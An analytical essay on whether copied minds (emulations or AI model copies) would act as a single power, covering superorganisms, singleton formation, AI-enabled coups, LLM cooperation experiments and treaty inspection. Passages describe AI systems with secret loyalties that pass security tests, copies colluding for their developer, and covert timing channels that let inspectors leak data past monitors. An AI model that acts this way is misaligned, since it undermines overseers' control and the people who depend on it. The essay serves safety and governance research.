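Shulman's argument that superorganisms would displace everyone else depends on Hanson's earlier account of wages. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the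 loan from its earnings.

She has the same reason to accept the next offer, and so do her copies. They keep accepting until the wages of contract lawyers have fallen to about the lowest that any of them will accept. By then many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs, but there are more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them are copies of her.

Hanson later estimated that almost all wages would be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. He calls these wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until most people earn only enough to live on. Emulations could be this poor without suffering hunger or pain.

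To see why a small advantage could be decisive, suppose two lineages rent hardware by the hour. One consists of self-concerned individuals, and the other is a superorganism whose members do 5% more work in the same time. The prices in this table are invented.

| Stage | Hourly earnings, self-concerned emulation | Hourly earnings, superorganism member | Hourly cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emulations | $10.00 | $10.50 | $2.00 |
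| After much copying | $6.00 | $6.30 | $3.00 |
| Self-concerned lineage breaks even | $4.00 | $4.20 | $4.00 |
| Superorganism breaks even | $3.90 | $4.10 | $4.10 |

At first both lineages make a profit on every copy, so both multiply, which pushes wages down and the price of hardware up. When the self-concerned lineage breaks even, the superorganism still makes 20 cents an hour on each member and keeps copying. By the last row, each self-concerned emulation is losing 20 cents an hour and will have to stop running when its savings run out. If wages had stayed at $10, it would have been only slightly poorer than a superorganism member.

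This happens only to emulations that live on their wages, as Shulman specifies. One that owned its hardware could carry on, although it would earn more by renting the hardware to the superorganism. Under Hanson's factor of four, somewhat less productive lineages could also survive. If wages settled at twice the cost of hardware, a lineage could be 40% less productive than its rivals and still cover that cost. Wages might stay above cost if lineages limited their numbers. Hanson suggests that some would centralise decisions about copying to recover the cost of training, as software companies recover the cost of development.

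A superorganism would find it easier than other lineages to profit from improving its emulations. If every improved emulation copied itself as much as it could, wages would soon fall again and whoever had paid for the improvement would earn little from it. To prevent this, ordinary emulations would need patents, and police to catch those who made illegal copies. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying without patents or police because they shared its aims.

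In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes wanted redistribution, such as a basic income, and regulation to slow the whole transition. Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of creating an emulation only if governments prevented the vast majority of possible emulations from existing. To stop selection as well, governments would have to severely limit the number of copies of each person. He also thought it unclear who should count as poor for redistribution, since a clan with very many copies would be rich as a whole even though each copy was poor.

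A country that limited copying would also have to worry about countries that didn't. If one country's economy doubled every four weeks and a stricter country's every 4.4 weeks, the first would grow 2.3 times as much as the second in a year. Shulman thinks the stricter country might abandon its rules to avoid falling behind, or the faster-growing country might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary.

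### War, policing and the route to a singleton

Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. In a society of self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware built with the spoils of war, so its members would see the losses as no worse than everyday deletion. The threat of retaliation, which protects nuclear powers today, would therefore deter a superorganism less.

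The example understates what the attacker would lose. Weapons that killed 90% of its emulations would also destroy the computers they ran on, and probably the factories that made those computers. An economy reduced to a tenth of its size needs 3.3 doublings to recover. At one doubling every four weeks, that would take only about three months, but a third power that had stayed out of the war could attack in the meantime. The winner would also gain few spoils from an enemy it had completely destroyed. Hanson thinks emulations need not fear death but would still fear the destruction that war causes. So it should still be possible to deter a superorganism by threatening its factories and saved minds.

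Shulman also describes a route to a singleton that doesn't require war. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one tested mind, and could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Its officials would not drift ideologically, because fresh copies would soon replace them. Such a government could ban dangerous weapons and uphold a liberal constitution, or it could run a permanent tyranny. Several superorganisms might also agree to form a singleton together, using joint teams to monitor compliance.

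Shulman concludes that emulation would make a singleton easier to form than one might otherwise expect. This increases the risk of a singleton with bad values but reduces the risk of the unrestrained competition that Bostrom describes in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Shulman doesn't estimate which effect is larger. Suppose superorganisms raise the chance of a singleton from 20% to 60%. If a singleton would turn out well half the time and competition a quarter of the time, the chance of a good future rises by ten percentage points. If those odds are swapped, it falls by ten. Competition might also change emulations' values before any singleton formed, so Shulman recommends carefully selecting and testing the earliest emulations.

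### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that emulations who share values would coordinate better, but perhaps not much better. He points out that loyalty is strong on small scales and weak on large ones, in both evolution and human organisations. The parts of one brain share aims more than the members of a species do, and the members of a firm share aims more than the citizens of a nation do.

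He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that any number of copies can store using almost no resources. But it may be impossible to separate values from the rest of a mind, and copies that adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things. Detecting and correcting this could take a lot of resources. Shared values don't guarantee coordination either, since two copies of a general might want the same victory and still disagree about where to attack.

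The historical record is not decisive, because no past organisation could test one member, copy it and reset the copies. Multicellular bodies are the nearest natural case, and they give Shulman some support. The trillions of cells in a human body have nearly the same genes, and huge numbers of them die for the body's benefit, though they don't do the same for other people's bodies.

Hanson's objection about specialisation is harder to answer. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be unable to easily merge what they have learned into one mind. Suppose a copy trained as an engineer and a copy trained as a diplomat each score 100 at their own job and 60 at the other's, while the best all-rounder scores 80 at both. A superorganism that reset everybody to the all-rounder would lose a fifth of its output, far more than the 5% advantage in the wage example. It could instead save a separate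 template for each profession, much as Shulman suggests for longer jobs. But then it would have to test hundreds of minds, and its diplomats and engineers might come to see the group's interests differently. Hanson adds that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so making them more devoted would probably weaken some other ability, such as mental agility.

He also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without anyone having to feel devoted to a superorganism. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. It should be much easier to find people who would accept these terms than people who would die for a clan. Emulations would need property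 rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort.

This answers the economic part of Shulman's argument well, but the political part much less well. Whoever owns the hardware can enforce a deletion contract by switching the hardware off, so spurs and training experiments don't require shared aims. But no court will enforce an agreement among people plotting to seize the government, and guards who serve for pay may accept a larger payment from someone else. Shulman lists political action among the activities for which formal legal methods are unavailable. Even in an economy that ran on contracts, a police force of tested and regularly reset copies would be very useful to whoever controlled it.

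Caplan (Econlib, 2016) questions whether emulations would have the rights that contracts require. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke. They could choose docile people, give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to show what they could do, and use the results against all the others. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's suggestion that selection might favour minds that like serving. Hanson agrees that slavery is possible but expects low wages to remove most of the profit. In the wage example, the owner of a superorganism member would make nothing once the member's earnings fell to the cost of its hardware.

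For the singleton argument, though, an owner's control matters more than his profit. A billion docile copies with one owner could act as a single power pursuing the owner's goals, even if they had no loyalty to one another.

Finally, Hanson argues that even if the benefits of sharing values outweighed the drawbacks, this would imply only that groups with shared values should be a bit larger than they are now, not that one of them should span the world. He expects all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and to coordinate a little better as a result. Shulman describes a way to keep copies loyal in numbers that no human army could reach, but he doesn't show that the gains from adding members continue until one group has everything, and Hanson doesn't show where they would stop. Hanson's claim that the benefits don't obviously outweigh the drawbacks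 is a reason to doubt a world-spanning superorganism, but not to rule one out.

### An economy of clans

Hanson's alternative is a competitive economy in which nearly all the workers are copies of a few people. He wrote in 1994 that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs. In *The Age of Em*, the copies of each original form a "clan" with a single name, such as John, and the 1,000 or so most productive clans earn most of the wages. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, says a clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

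These clans would resemble a superorganism in some ways. Members would trust one another more than families or identical twins do now. A clan would raise money, accept liability for its members, negotiate their wages and represent them in politics. Hanson thinks nepotism would be a bigger problem than it is today and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it.

But most emulations would spend their days with emulations of other people, not with their own copies. In the larger labour markets, whole teams would start work together, socialise mainly with each other, and retire or end together. Hanson's *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulations would base their identity less on individual personality and more on their team.

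Clans would also have to work at staying united, for example by keeping members from competing or arguing with each other. Hanson had written earlier that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He expected a member of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from the rest, including in its values.

This economy would develop only if emulations arrived while demand for human-like workers was still strong. Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities at that point. His assumption now looks doubtful, since AI is already far ahead of emulation.

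### Would the clans stay separate?

If 1,000 clans were equal in size, each would have 0.1% of the economy, but they probably wouldn't stay equal. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. One reason is that people would learn which clans were best at which jobs. New adjustments to minds and random changes in each clan's wealth would also contribute.

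Random changes alone could have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 equal clans each randomly gain or lose about 10% relative to the others in every year the emulations experience. Hanson expects most emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

| Years experienced by emulations | Calendar time | Rough share of the largest clan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 1.5% |
| 400 | 5 months | 8% |
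| 900 | 11 months | 20% |

Hanson roughly estimates that the era would last a year or two of calendar time. On these assumptions, chance would make one clan very large by then but probably wouldn't give it half of everything. If the yearly swings were 20%, the clan would reach the same shares in a quarter of the time. Gwern's *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a society of biological clones, adds that low-earning clans would regularly die out. People could start new clans by scanning more humans, but these would compete with clans that had far more experience.

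Hanson also expects clans to form shifting coalitions that dominate the politics of many firms and cities, and emulations to try many policies for limiting these coalitions. To build trust within a coalition, two emulations could each put a copy into a sealed "safe", let the copies share secrets, and receive only a yes or no. One clan could therefore convince another that a plan was sound without revealing it. Strong central rulers would also be more feasible than they are now, because they could run faster than their subjects and fill trusted posts with their own spurs.

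Hanson nevertheless doubted that emulations would take over by force. He compared them to short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but might then have to worry about who would be next, and have many tall friends. For the same reason, he advised integrating emulations into society instead of segregating them. The argument is reassuring if members of different clans work in mixed teams, since an attack on another clan would hurt their own colleagues. It is less reassuring about superorganisms, because short people don't organise massacres partly because each would have to trust millions of strangers, and copies with tested loyalties would not have this problem.

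The clans are therefore more likely to stay separate if they don't become superorganisms. Loose clans might even break up, a variation Hanson discusses. A few hundred superorganisms would be more dangerous to each other, but they would not merge automatically, because copying keeps values the same within a lineage but doesn't reconcile one lineage with another. They would need treaties, conquest or a gradual concentration of ownership to become one power. A regulator could rule this out only if it could block mergers anywhere in the world and defeat any group of clans that resisted, and it would then come very close to being a singleton itself by Bostrom's definition.

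## Copies of one AI system as a single actor

Copies of an AI system start out identical, as copies of an emulated person do, but they usually work for different people. In a note on Bostrom's chapter about decisive advantage, KatjaGrace imagines an AI so capable that all its running copies together could do more than the rest of humanity. Even then, no one would necessarily dominate the world, because different parties might control different copies, which she points out is usual for new technologies.

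A developer might sell versions of its system to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. In a sense the AI would then have taken over the world, but its copies would be acting for much of society. The developer might instead keep the system to itself and hope to take over. KatjaGrace doubts the choice will be hard, because circumstances will probably make one option obviously better. For example, a lone inventor of writing might have dreamed of seizing power with it, but probably should have shared it.

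What copies do when their tasks conflict is a better test of how many strategic agents there are than counting the copies or adding up what they can do, neither of which can tell us. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit use the same AI. If each copy argues as well as it can for its own client, the copies are two agents, however similar they are. If they quietly settle on an outcome that suits the developer, they are parts of one agent. Identical instructions don't guarantee that copies act as one, since two copies that each have to "win the case for my client" have opposite aims.

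Customers may also have less control over the copies they use than they think, because a developer that runs every copy on its own computers can change them all with one update. The developer can't do this to copies that other people run after downloading the system's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds.

### Why copies might act together

Copies with identical weights have the same skills and, before anyone instructs them, the same inclinations. A developer that has trained one copy to repair turbines can give that skill to every other copy by copying a file. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to run many copies of an AGI and let them share what they learn, and that it might then be useful to think of the whole group as one AGI. The essay compares the group to humanity as chimpanzees would see it. No single human was clever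 enough to take over the world, but millions of humans could build on each other's knowledge. However, humans took over the world while fighting wars among themselves, so a group can displace its rivals without being a single agent.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives an economic reason to expect something closer to a single agent. A large firm can spread its fixed costs, such as product design, over more output. But it also needs more managers, meetings and checks, and these coordination costs rise faster than the number of workers. Companies therefore tend to stop growing at a certain size.

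Suppose a firm has fixed costs of $1 million a year, and coordination costs it $100 a year per worker for every worker it employs. With n workers, its overhead per worker is

1,000,000/n + 100n

The last column of the table shows the overhead if coordination became 99% cheaper.

| Workers | Overhead per worker | With cheaper coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $101,000 | $100,010 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $10,100 |
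| 1,000 | $101,000 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000,100 | $10,100 |

The original firm does best with 100 workers, and the firm with cheaper coordination does best with 1,000. If coordination cost nothing, the firm would always gain by growing.

Wei Dai argues that many of a firm's coordination costs arise because its people want different things. Employees hide mistakes, managers protect their own departments, and the firm pays other people to watch them. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all of these costs would disappear.

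Mergers would bring further gains. Suppose one monopoly makes a chip for $20 and sells it for $60, and another could turn the chip into a product worth $50 to a customer. The second company won't buy the chip, although making the product would create $30 of value. If the companies merged, the chip division could supply the chip at cost and the other division would make the product. Wei Dai sees no reason, purely in terms of output, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thinks some countries may foresee this and put all their industries under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, which would let them outcompete countries that refused.

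### Costs that shared values don't remove

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that in his experience of large companies, his aims hadn't conflicted with the company's, but its plan was so large and complex that he couldn't easily understand it. Copies of one AGI might have the same difficulty, since they would still have to tell each other what they knew and what they were doing.

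In the example, even small remaining coordination costs greatly limit the best number of workers. That number is the square root of 1,000,000/c, where c is the coordination cost, which starts at $100. Raising the best number from 100 to a million would require coordination to become 100 million times cheaper.

Wei Dai answered with Hanson's idea that a giant firm could run its divisions like separate companies, with a chief executive who steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them brings a gain. If this stopped coordination costs per worker from rising, nothing in the formula would limit the firm's size. Shah worried that each division might become the only supplier in its field, leaving the firm with no alternative if that division was inefficient. But he came to agree that conflicts of interest cost firms significantly more than other coordination problems do. Wei Dai kept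 some doubt, because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

An efficient merger may also be illegal. Shah expected existing laws against monopolies to keep companies from gaining too much power, and was more worried about governments. Wei Dai thought countries limit the size of firms partly because oversized firms are inefficient, so the limits might not last once size no longer made firms inefficient. Shah then asked what countries are competing for, since a less efficient country doesn't vanish. Wei Dai thought such a country would slowly lose bargaining power until its opinions hardly affected the future.

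Wei Dai recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as though it might outperform free markets. He admitted that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory, as he was doing. Soviet planners received false reports from managers who wanted to look good. Loyal copies wouldn't send such reports, but they would still have to find out what millions of people want and what each factory can do.

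### Many services with different instructions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) rejects the assumption that a collection of highly capable AI systems would behave as one agent. He pictures advanced AI as a wide range of services, such as translating a text, designing a part or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. Each service performs a limited task and has no reason to pursue anything beyond it. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can keep improving without any single system improving itself.

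Services can also compete or criticise each other's work, so a client who distrusts one can consult its rival. Drexler argues that treating them all as one agent would wrongly rule this out. He adds that a service that always gives the same output for the same input can't negotiate, so it can't adapt its behaviour to help another system deceive the client.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Their theorem does not show that copies of an AI system would act as a single agent. A system that acts only once meets the conditions trivially, as Drexler points out, and a group of consistent agents need not be consistent as a group. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and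 C to A, so the group has no best plan.

Drexler acknowledges that services can be unsafe, since people could combine them into a single powerful agent and agent-like behaviour could also emerge by accident. His picture has held up only partly since 2019. Companies do sell AI as services, but thousands of these services now often run on the same general-purpose model, so a client who asks for a second opinion may get it from another copy of the same system.

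The same difficulty affects proposals for AI systems to police each other. A participant in the discussion on KatjaGrace's post quoted the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2007 suggestion that AI systems and people could live under a constitution that the AI systems would enforce on one another. This would work much less well if the enforcers and offenders were copies with the same hidden aims.

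Copies behave differently when they have different instructions or experiences. Today's language models usually keep the same weights while people use them, so a copy's experience affects it only through the text it is working with, called its context, and any notes it has saved. A developer can undo the divergence by deleting both, but the copy then loses what it learned, just as an emulation does when it is reset. Future systems may change their weights as they work, which would make the divergence harder to undo.

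Wei Dai expects that AGI copies could specialise while keeping the same values, and so form larger groups than Shulman's superorganisms of emulations could. But some evidence indicates that context alone can change whom a copy favours. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed language-model agents in groups and let them allocate points. A bare group label had a large effect only when agents lost nothing by giving points away. Agents were influenced more by what they had seen other members do. When the history showed their own group favouring the other group, agents on all fifteen models did the same. An invitation could also persuade agents on weaker models to leave their group. The groups were arbitrary, so the experiment didn't test loyalty among copies as such, but it suggests that a shared label does little to keep agents loyal.

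### The person who commands the copies

Copies don't need aims of their own to act as one power if they all obey the same person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize a state now needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs, so leaders could replace them.
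3. Whoever controls the AI systems' loyalties would then control the state's forces.
4. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore carry out a coup without winning much human support.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much the first step matters. It collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

A head of government could carry out the replacement openly, by filling the army and civil service with AI systems that answer only to him. The leaders of an AI company could do it secretly, for example by selling military robots that pass every security test but obey those leaders when a coup begins. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider people who keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design to gain power until they can stage a coup.

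Secret loyalties are the most serious problem for KatjaGrace's point about dispersed control. Thousands of customers could each believe their copies worked for them, while one person could direct every copy. Until that person gave an order, the situation would look just like the harmless one she describes.

Under the proposed safeguards, AI companies would make and enforce rules against misuse, so that their systems refuse to help with a coup. They would also share their most capable systems with several parties and let outsiders check for secret loyalties. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

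As a rough calculation, suppose each supplier of police robots has a 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. A state that buys all its robots from one supplier has a 5% chance of losing control of them all. If three suppliers each provide a third, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least two are disloyal is about 0.7%, and those two would also have to serve the same person. But the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal robots could defeat the disloyal third.

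The argument is weaker while replacement is incomplete, because the remaining people can still refuse. A ruler who replaced everybody would have nobody left to stop the AI systems if they had hidden aims of their own. A successful coup would give its leader control of only one country. To form a singleton, the leader would still need either a large enough lead over other countries or their agreement.

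### Experiments on cooperation between copies

Copies without a common commander might still cooperate because each expects the others to reason as it does. Researchers often test this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

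Now suppose both players intend to defect, but one thinks that if it switches to cooperating, the other will switch too with probability b. Switching gives it 2b points on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so it should switch if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence of what a similar player will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the other player to do anything.

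In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. But GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never at 100%.

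The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly because they expected to gain, and seldom out of concern for the two players' combined payoff. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also easy to mislead, as they responded to the score even when it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which matters for predicting whether a million copies would act together.

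Kundu and colleagues also note that exact copies are rare in practice. To be exact copies, two systems would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. They cite a finding by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) that cooperation depends on whether agents expect to reason alike, not on whether they are the same model.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested the effect of identity more directly by telling models that they were playing a 20-round game with either "another AI agent" or themselves. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, each point contributed returned 0.8 to the contributor and gave 0.8 to the other player.

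In the first two studies, the claim that a model was playing itself was false, but it changed contributions by up to 4 points a round. The direction depended on the instructions. With the first set of prompts, three of the four models generally contributed less under this claim when told to put the common good first, and more when told to maximise their own points. In the third study, four real copies of each model played together, and telling them so made a statistically significant difference in seven of the twelve comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more when instructed to seek mutual benefit, but Llama 4 Maverick gave less when instructed to play selfishly.

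Information about identity can also harm cooperation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents in mixed teams cooperated less well when they knew each teammate's model family, even though the team succeeded or failed as a whole.

Copies may also share a tendency to defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that four Anthropic models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. If two copies each defect 95% of the time, independently of each other, both will defect in about 90% of their games, so they will behave alike without being a single actor.

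These experiments mostly varied what a model was told about the other players, and they gave each copy its own score. Copies that shared a goal would face no dilemma, because each would choose whatever made the total score highest. The results are therefore evidence about similar agents with separate interests, and provide little evidence about an AGI whose copies share a goal.

If a large group of copies worked together on a task, they might have done so because they were alike or only because they could exchange messages. Researchers could test this by giving the same task and message channel to a group of copies and a group of different models, then comparing how many agents in each group joined in.

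## A singleton by agreement, and how long any singleton would last

Powers that can't safely attack one another might still form a singleton by agreement. Each would need to know that the others were keeping the agreement, and software minds might be much more thorough inspectors than people.

### Inspectors that forget what they saw

Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other. Copies of one emulated person run the first country's government, and copies of somebody else run the second's. Both would like a treaty restricting dangerous technologies, but such a treaty would fail without inspections, and an inspector who can look everywhere will also learn things that would help in an attack. Shulman's proposal deals with this in four steps:

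1. The countries form joint inspection teams that contain copies from both governments.
2. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects the copies from tampering, and all members can check the sensory data that reaches it.
3. Every inspector has its own way of alerting the world to a violation. Messages must be short, to prevent codes, and public.
4. The program regularly returns the inspectors to a saved state, which erases what they have seen.

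The teams would watch and test every citizen for violations. A country could let them in without fearing that anyone would use what they learned to attack it, except as punishment for breaking the treaty.

Short messages can still carry secrets. About 36 binary digits are enough to identify the 100-metre square of the Earth's surface that contains a missile silo. An inspector that reported "compliant" or "violation" once a day could send the location in 36 days. Resets wouldn't prevent this, because a fresh copy that knew the date could look at the silo again and send the next digit. However, everyone would see that about half its reports were false alarms. If the inspector could also choose the second at which it reported, the timing alone would carry 16 binary digits a day, enough to send the location in three days without a false alarm. The reports would therefore have to follow a fixed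 schedule.

A bigger difficulty is that a country might run uninspected copies on a computer it hadn't declared. To rule this out, the parties would have to track chips from the factory onwards. They would also have to trust the hardware that ran the inspection program, since reading the code doesn't show what a chip does with it.

Shulman thinks that scaling up these methods could combine many superorganisms into a global singleton. Two countries that only inspected each other would still be separate powers bound by a contract. They would become a singleton once joint forces acted on the alarms and neither country could withdraw. According to Shulman, emulations would probably try to form a singleton if they could, to escape unrestrained competition, but they would have to succeed before dispersing into space.

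### Building a successor together

Two AI systems with different goals could go further and replace themselves with a single system that served both sets of goals. Suppose A and B together hold 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner, and A would have a 60% chance of winning. On average A would end up with 48 units and B with 32, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68.

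As with Assadi's two countries, an ordinary treaty might not hold if A became stronger. A and B would avoid this problem by building a joint successor. They would agree on its design, supervise its construction together, test it, transfer their resources to it and shut down, leaving no separate parties to renegotiate.

They would have to specify the combined goal carefully. Suppose the successor has 100 units of resources and scores 0.6 points for each unit it spends on A's purpose and 0.4 for each unit it spends on B's. Spending everything on A's purpose scores 60, while a 90–10 split scores 58, so a system that maximised the total would give B nothing. A fixed division of resources would protect B better.

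Before shutting down, each party would need evidence that the successor had the agreed goals, that its hardware ran the agreed software, and that the other party hadn't kept a hidden copy of itself. Present methods can't verify the goals of large neural networks, because researchers can't reliably read a system's goals from its weights. Even if that changes, hidden copies may still be difficult to rule out, since a copy takes up little space.

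Emulations would find it even harder to merge if Hanson is right that a mind's values may be inseparable from the rest of the mind. They might do better with a joint government in which copies from each lineage kept their own values.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments came closest to an agreement of this kind in 1946, with the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee, presented it to the United Nations in June. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb, starting with the mines, and would inspect all other atomic activities. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the authority was working.

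Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and would work out controls separately. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had no chance of being adopted.

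Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspection as a cover for spying, so they would have had less to fear from Shulman's inspectors, who would have forgotten everything. But the inspectors couldn't have settled which side should give something up first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and halted its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build more.

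Better inspection would not have settled the dispute over the veto either, and two emulated governments would face the same dispute after an alarm. If each could veto the response, a violator could protect itself, and if neither could, the side with fewer allies could not stop the others from acting against it.

### Races between AI projects

Bostrom also considers cooperation between projects trying to build AI. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's session on that part of his book, describes a "race dynamic" in which several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal. Each may then neglect safety to improve its chance of winning. According to the session's notes, if safety precautions brought a project no benefit, nobody would take any, even without a race. But a team gains nothing by winning if its AI destroys the world, so each must balance its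 chance of winning against the chance that victory will be worth having.

Suppose two equally capable teams each choose a safety level, the chance that their AI will cause no disaster if they win. A team's chance of winning is 50% plus its rival's safety level minus its own. If both choose 100%, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. If one team then cuts its level to 75%, its chance of winning rises to 75% and its chance of a safe victory rises to 56% (0.75 × 0.75). Its rival has the same incentive to cut. Both end up at a safety level of 50%, where neither gains by changing its level alone and each has only a 25% chance of a safe victory.

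Sharing the benefits would reduce the temptation. The next table shows where the teams end up if a winner that avoids disaster gives the loser a fixed share.

| Loser's share of the benefits | Safety level both teams choose |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 67% |
| One third | 100% |

In this example, the race can become safe even if the loser is promised less than an equal share, but the loser has to believe the promise. A team with superintelligence might be able to break it without consequences. One participant in the reading group expected this, and thought the only hope was to entangle the parties so early and thoroughly that none could seize the prize by cheating.

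Bostrom thinks people might agree on fair shares more easily than expected, because extra resources matter less to those who already have plenty. That may not hold if resources can buy extra years of life. Agreement should also be easier before anyone knows who will win, but at that stage few people think the project important. For this period he proposes a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

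Early collaboration wouldn't necessarily lead to a singleton. It might leave several parties with comparable power when one project would otherwise have taken over the world. A single international project would keep control in one place, but Bostrom thinks it might need security measures that are almost infeasible, including near-total isolation from the rest of the world.

*Superintelligence 28* reproduces comments by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who objects that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building AI is a long series of small steps. He also doubts that safety and capability conflict as much as the simple model assumes. Customers may prefer products from careful companies, and systems that work closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, a team in the example that cut its safety level would gain less ground on its rival, or none.

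Another participant expected an international software project to run late and over budget. He suggested that one team in one place write the software while teams from elsewhere monitor the work, learn to understand it and look for flaws. This arrangement would be closer to Shulman's inspectors than to a world laboratory.

### What has ended dictatorships

However a singleton forms, its importance depends largely on whether it lasts. Bostrom writes that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent all internal challenges.

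The nearest historical examples are totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of people's lives. Bryan Caplan examines them in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), which Econlib's *What the Future Holds* summarizes. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before losing World War II. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and moved towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes must be short-lived or whether these outcomes were lucky accidents.

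He thinks how long a totalitarian state lasts depends on succession. It needs new leaders as committed as the old ones. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals, and what they see abroad weakens their commitment.

Caplan is blunter in a blog post, Econlib (2010), where he says that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He argues that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and kept control. Nobody can test this, and terror might not have rescued a stagnant economy. But North Korea gives his claim some support, because three generations of one family have ruled there since 1948 while South Korea grew rich next door.

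Copied minds would remove some of the causes of collapse but not all.

| Threat to the regime | What copying could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The leader dies | A saved ruler would need no successor | The ruler might change his mind |
| Officials become disloyal | Tested copies could replace them and be reset | A flaw in the original would affect every copy |
| Freer countries set an example | Officials could be copies that know little of them | Ignorance would leave the regime behind its rivals |
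| A foreign power wins a war | The army might be more loyal | The regime could still lose |

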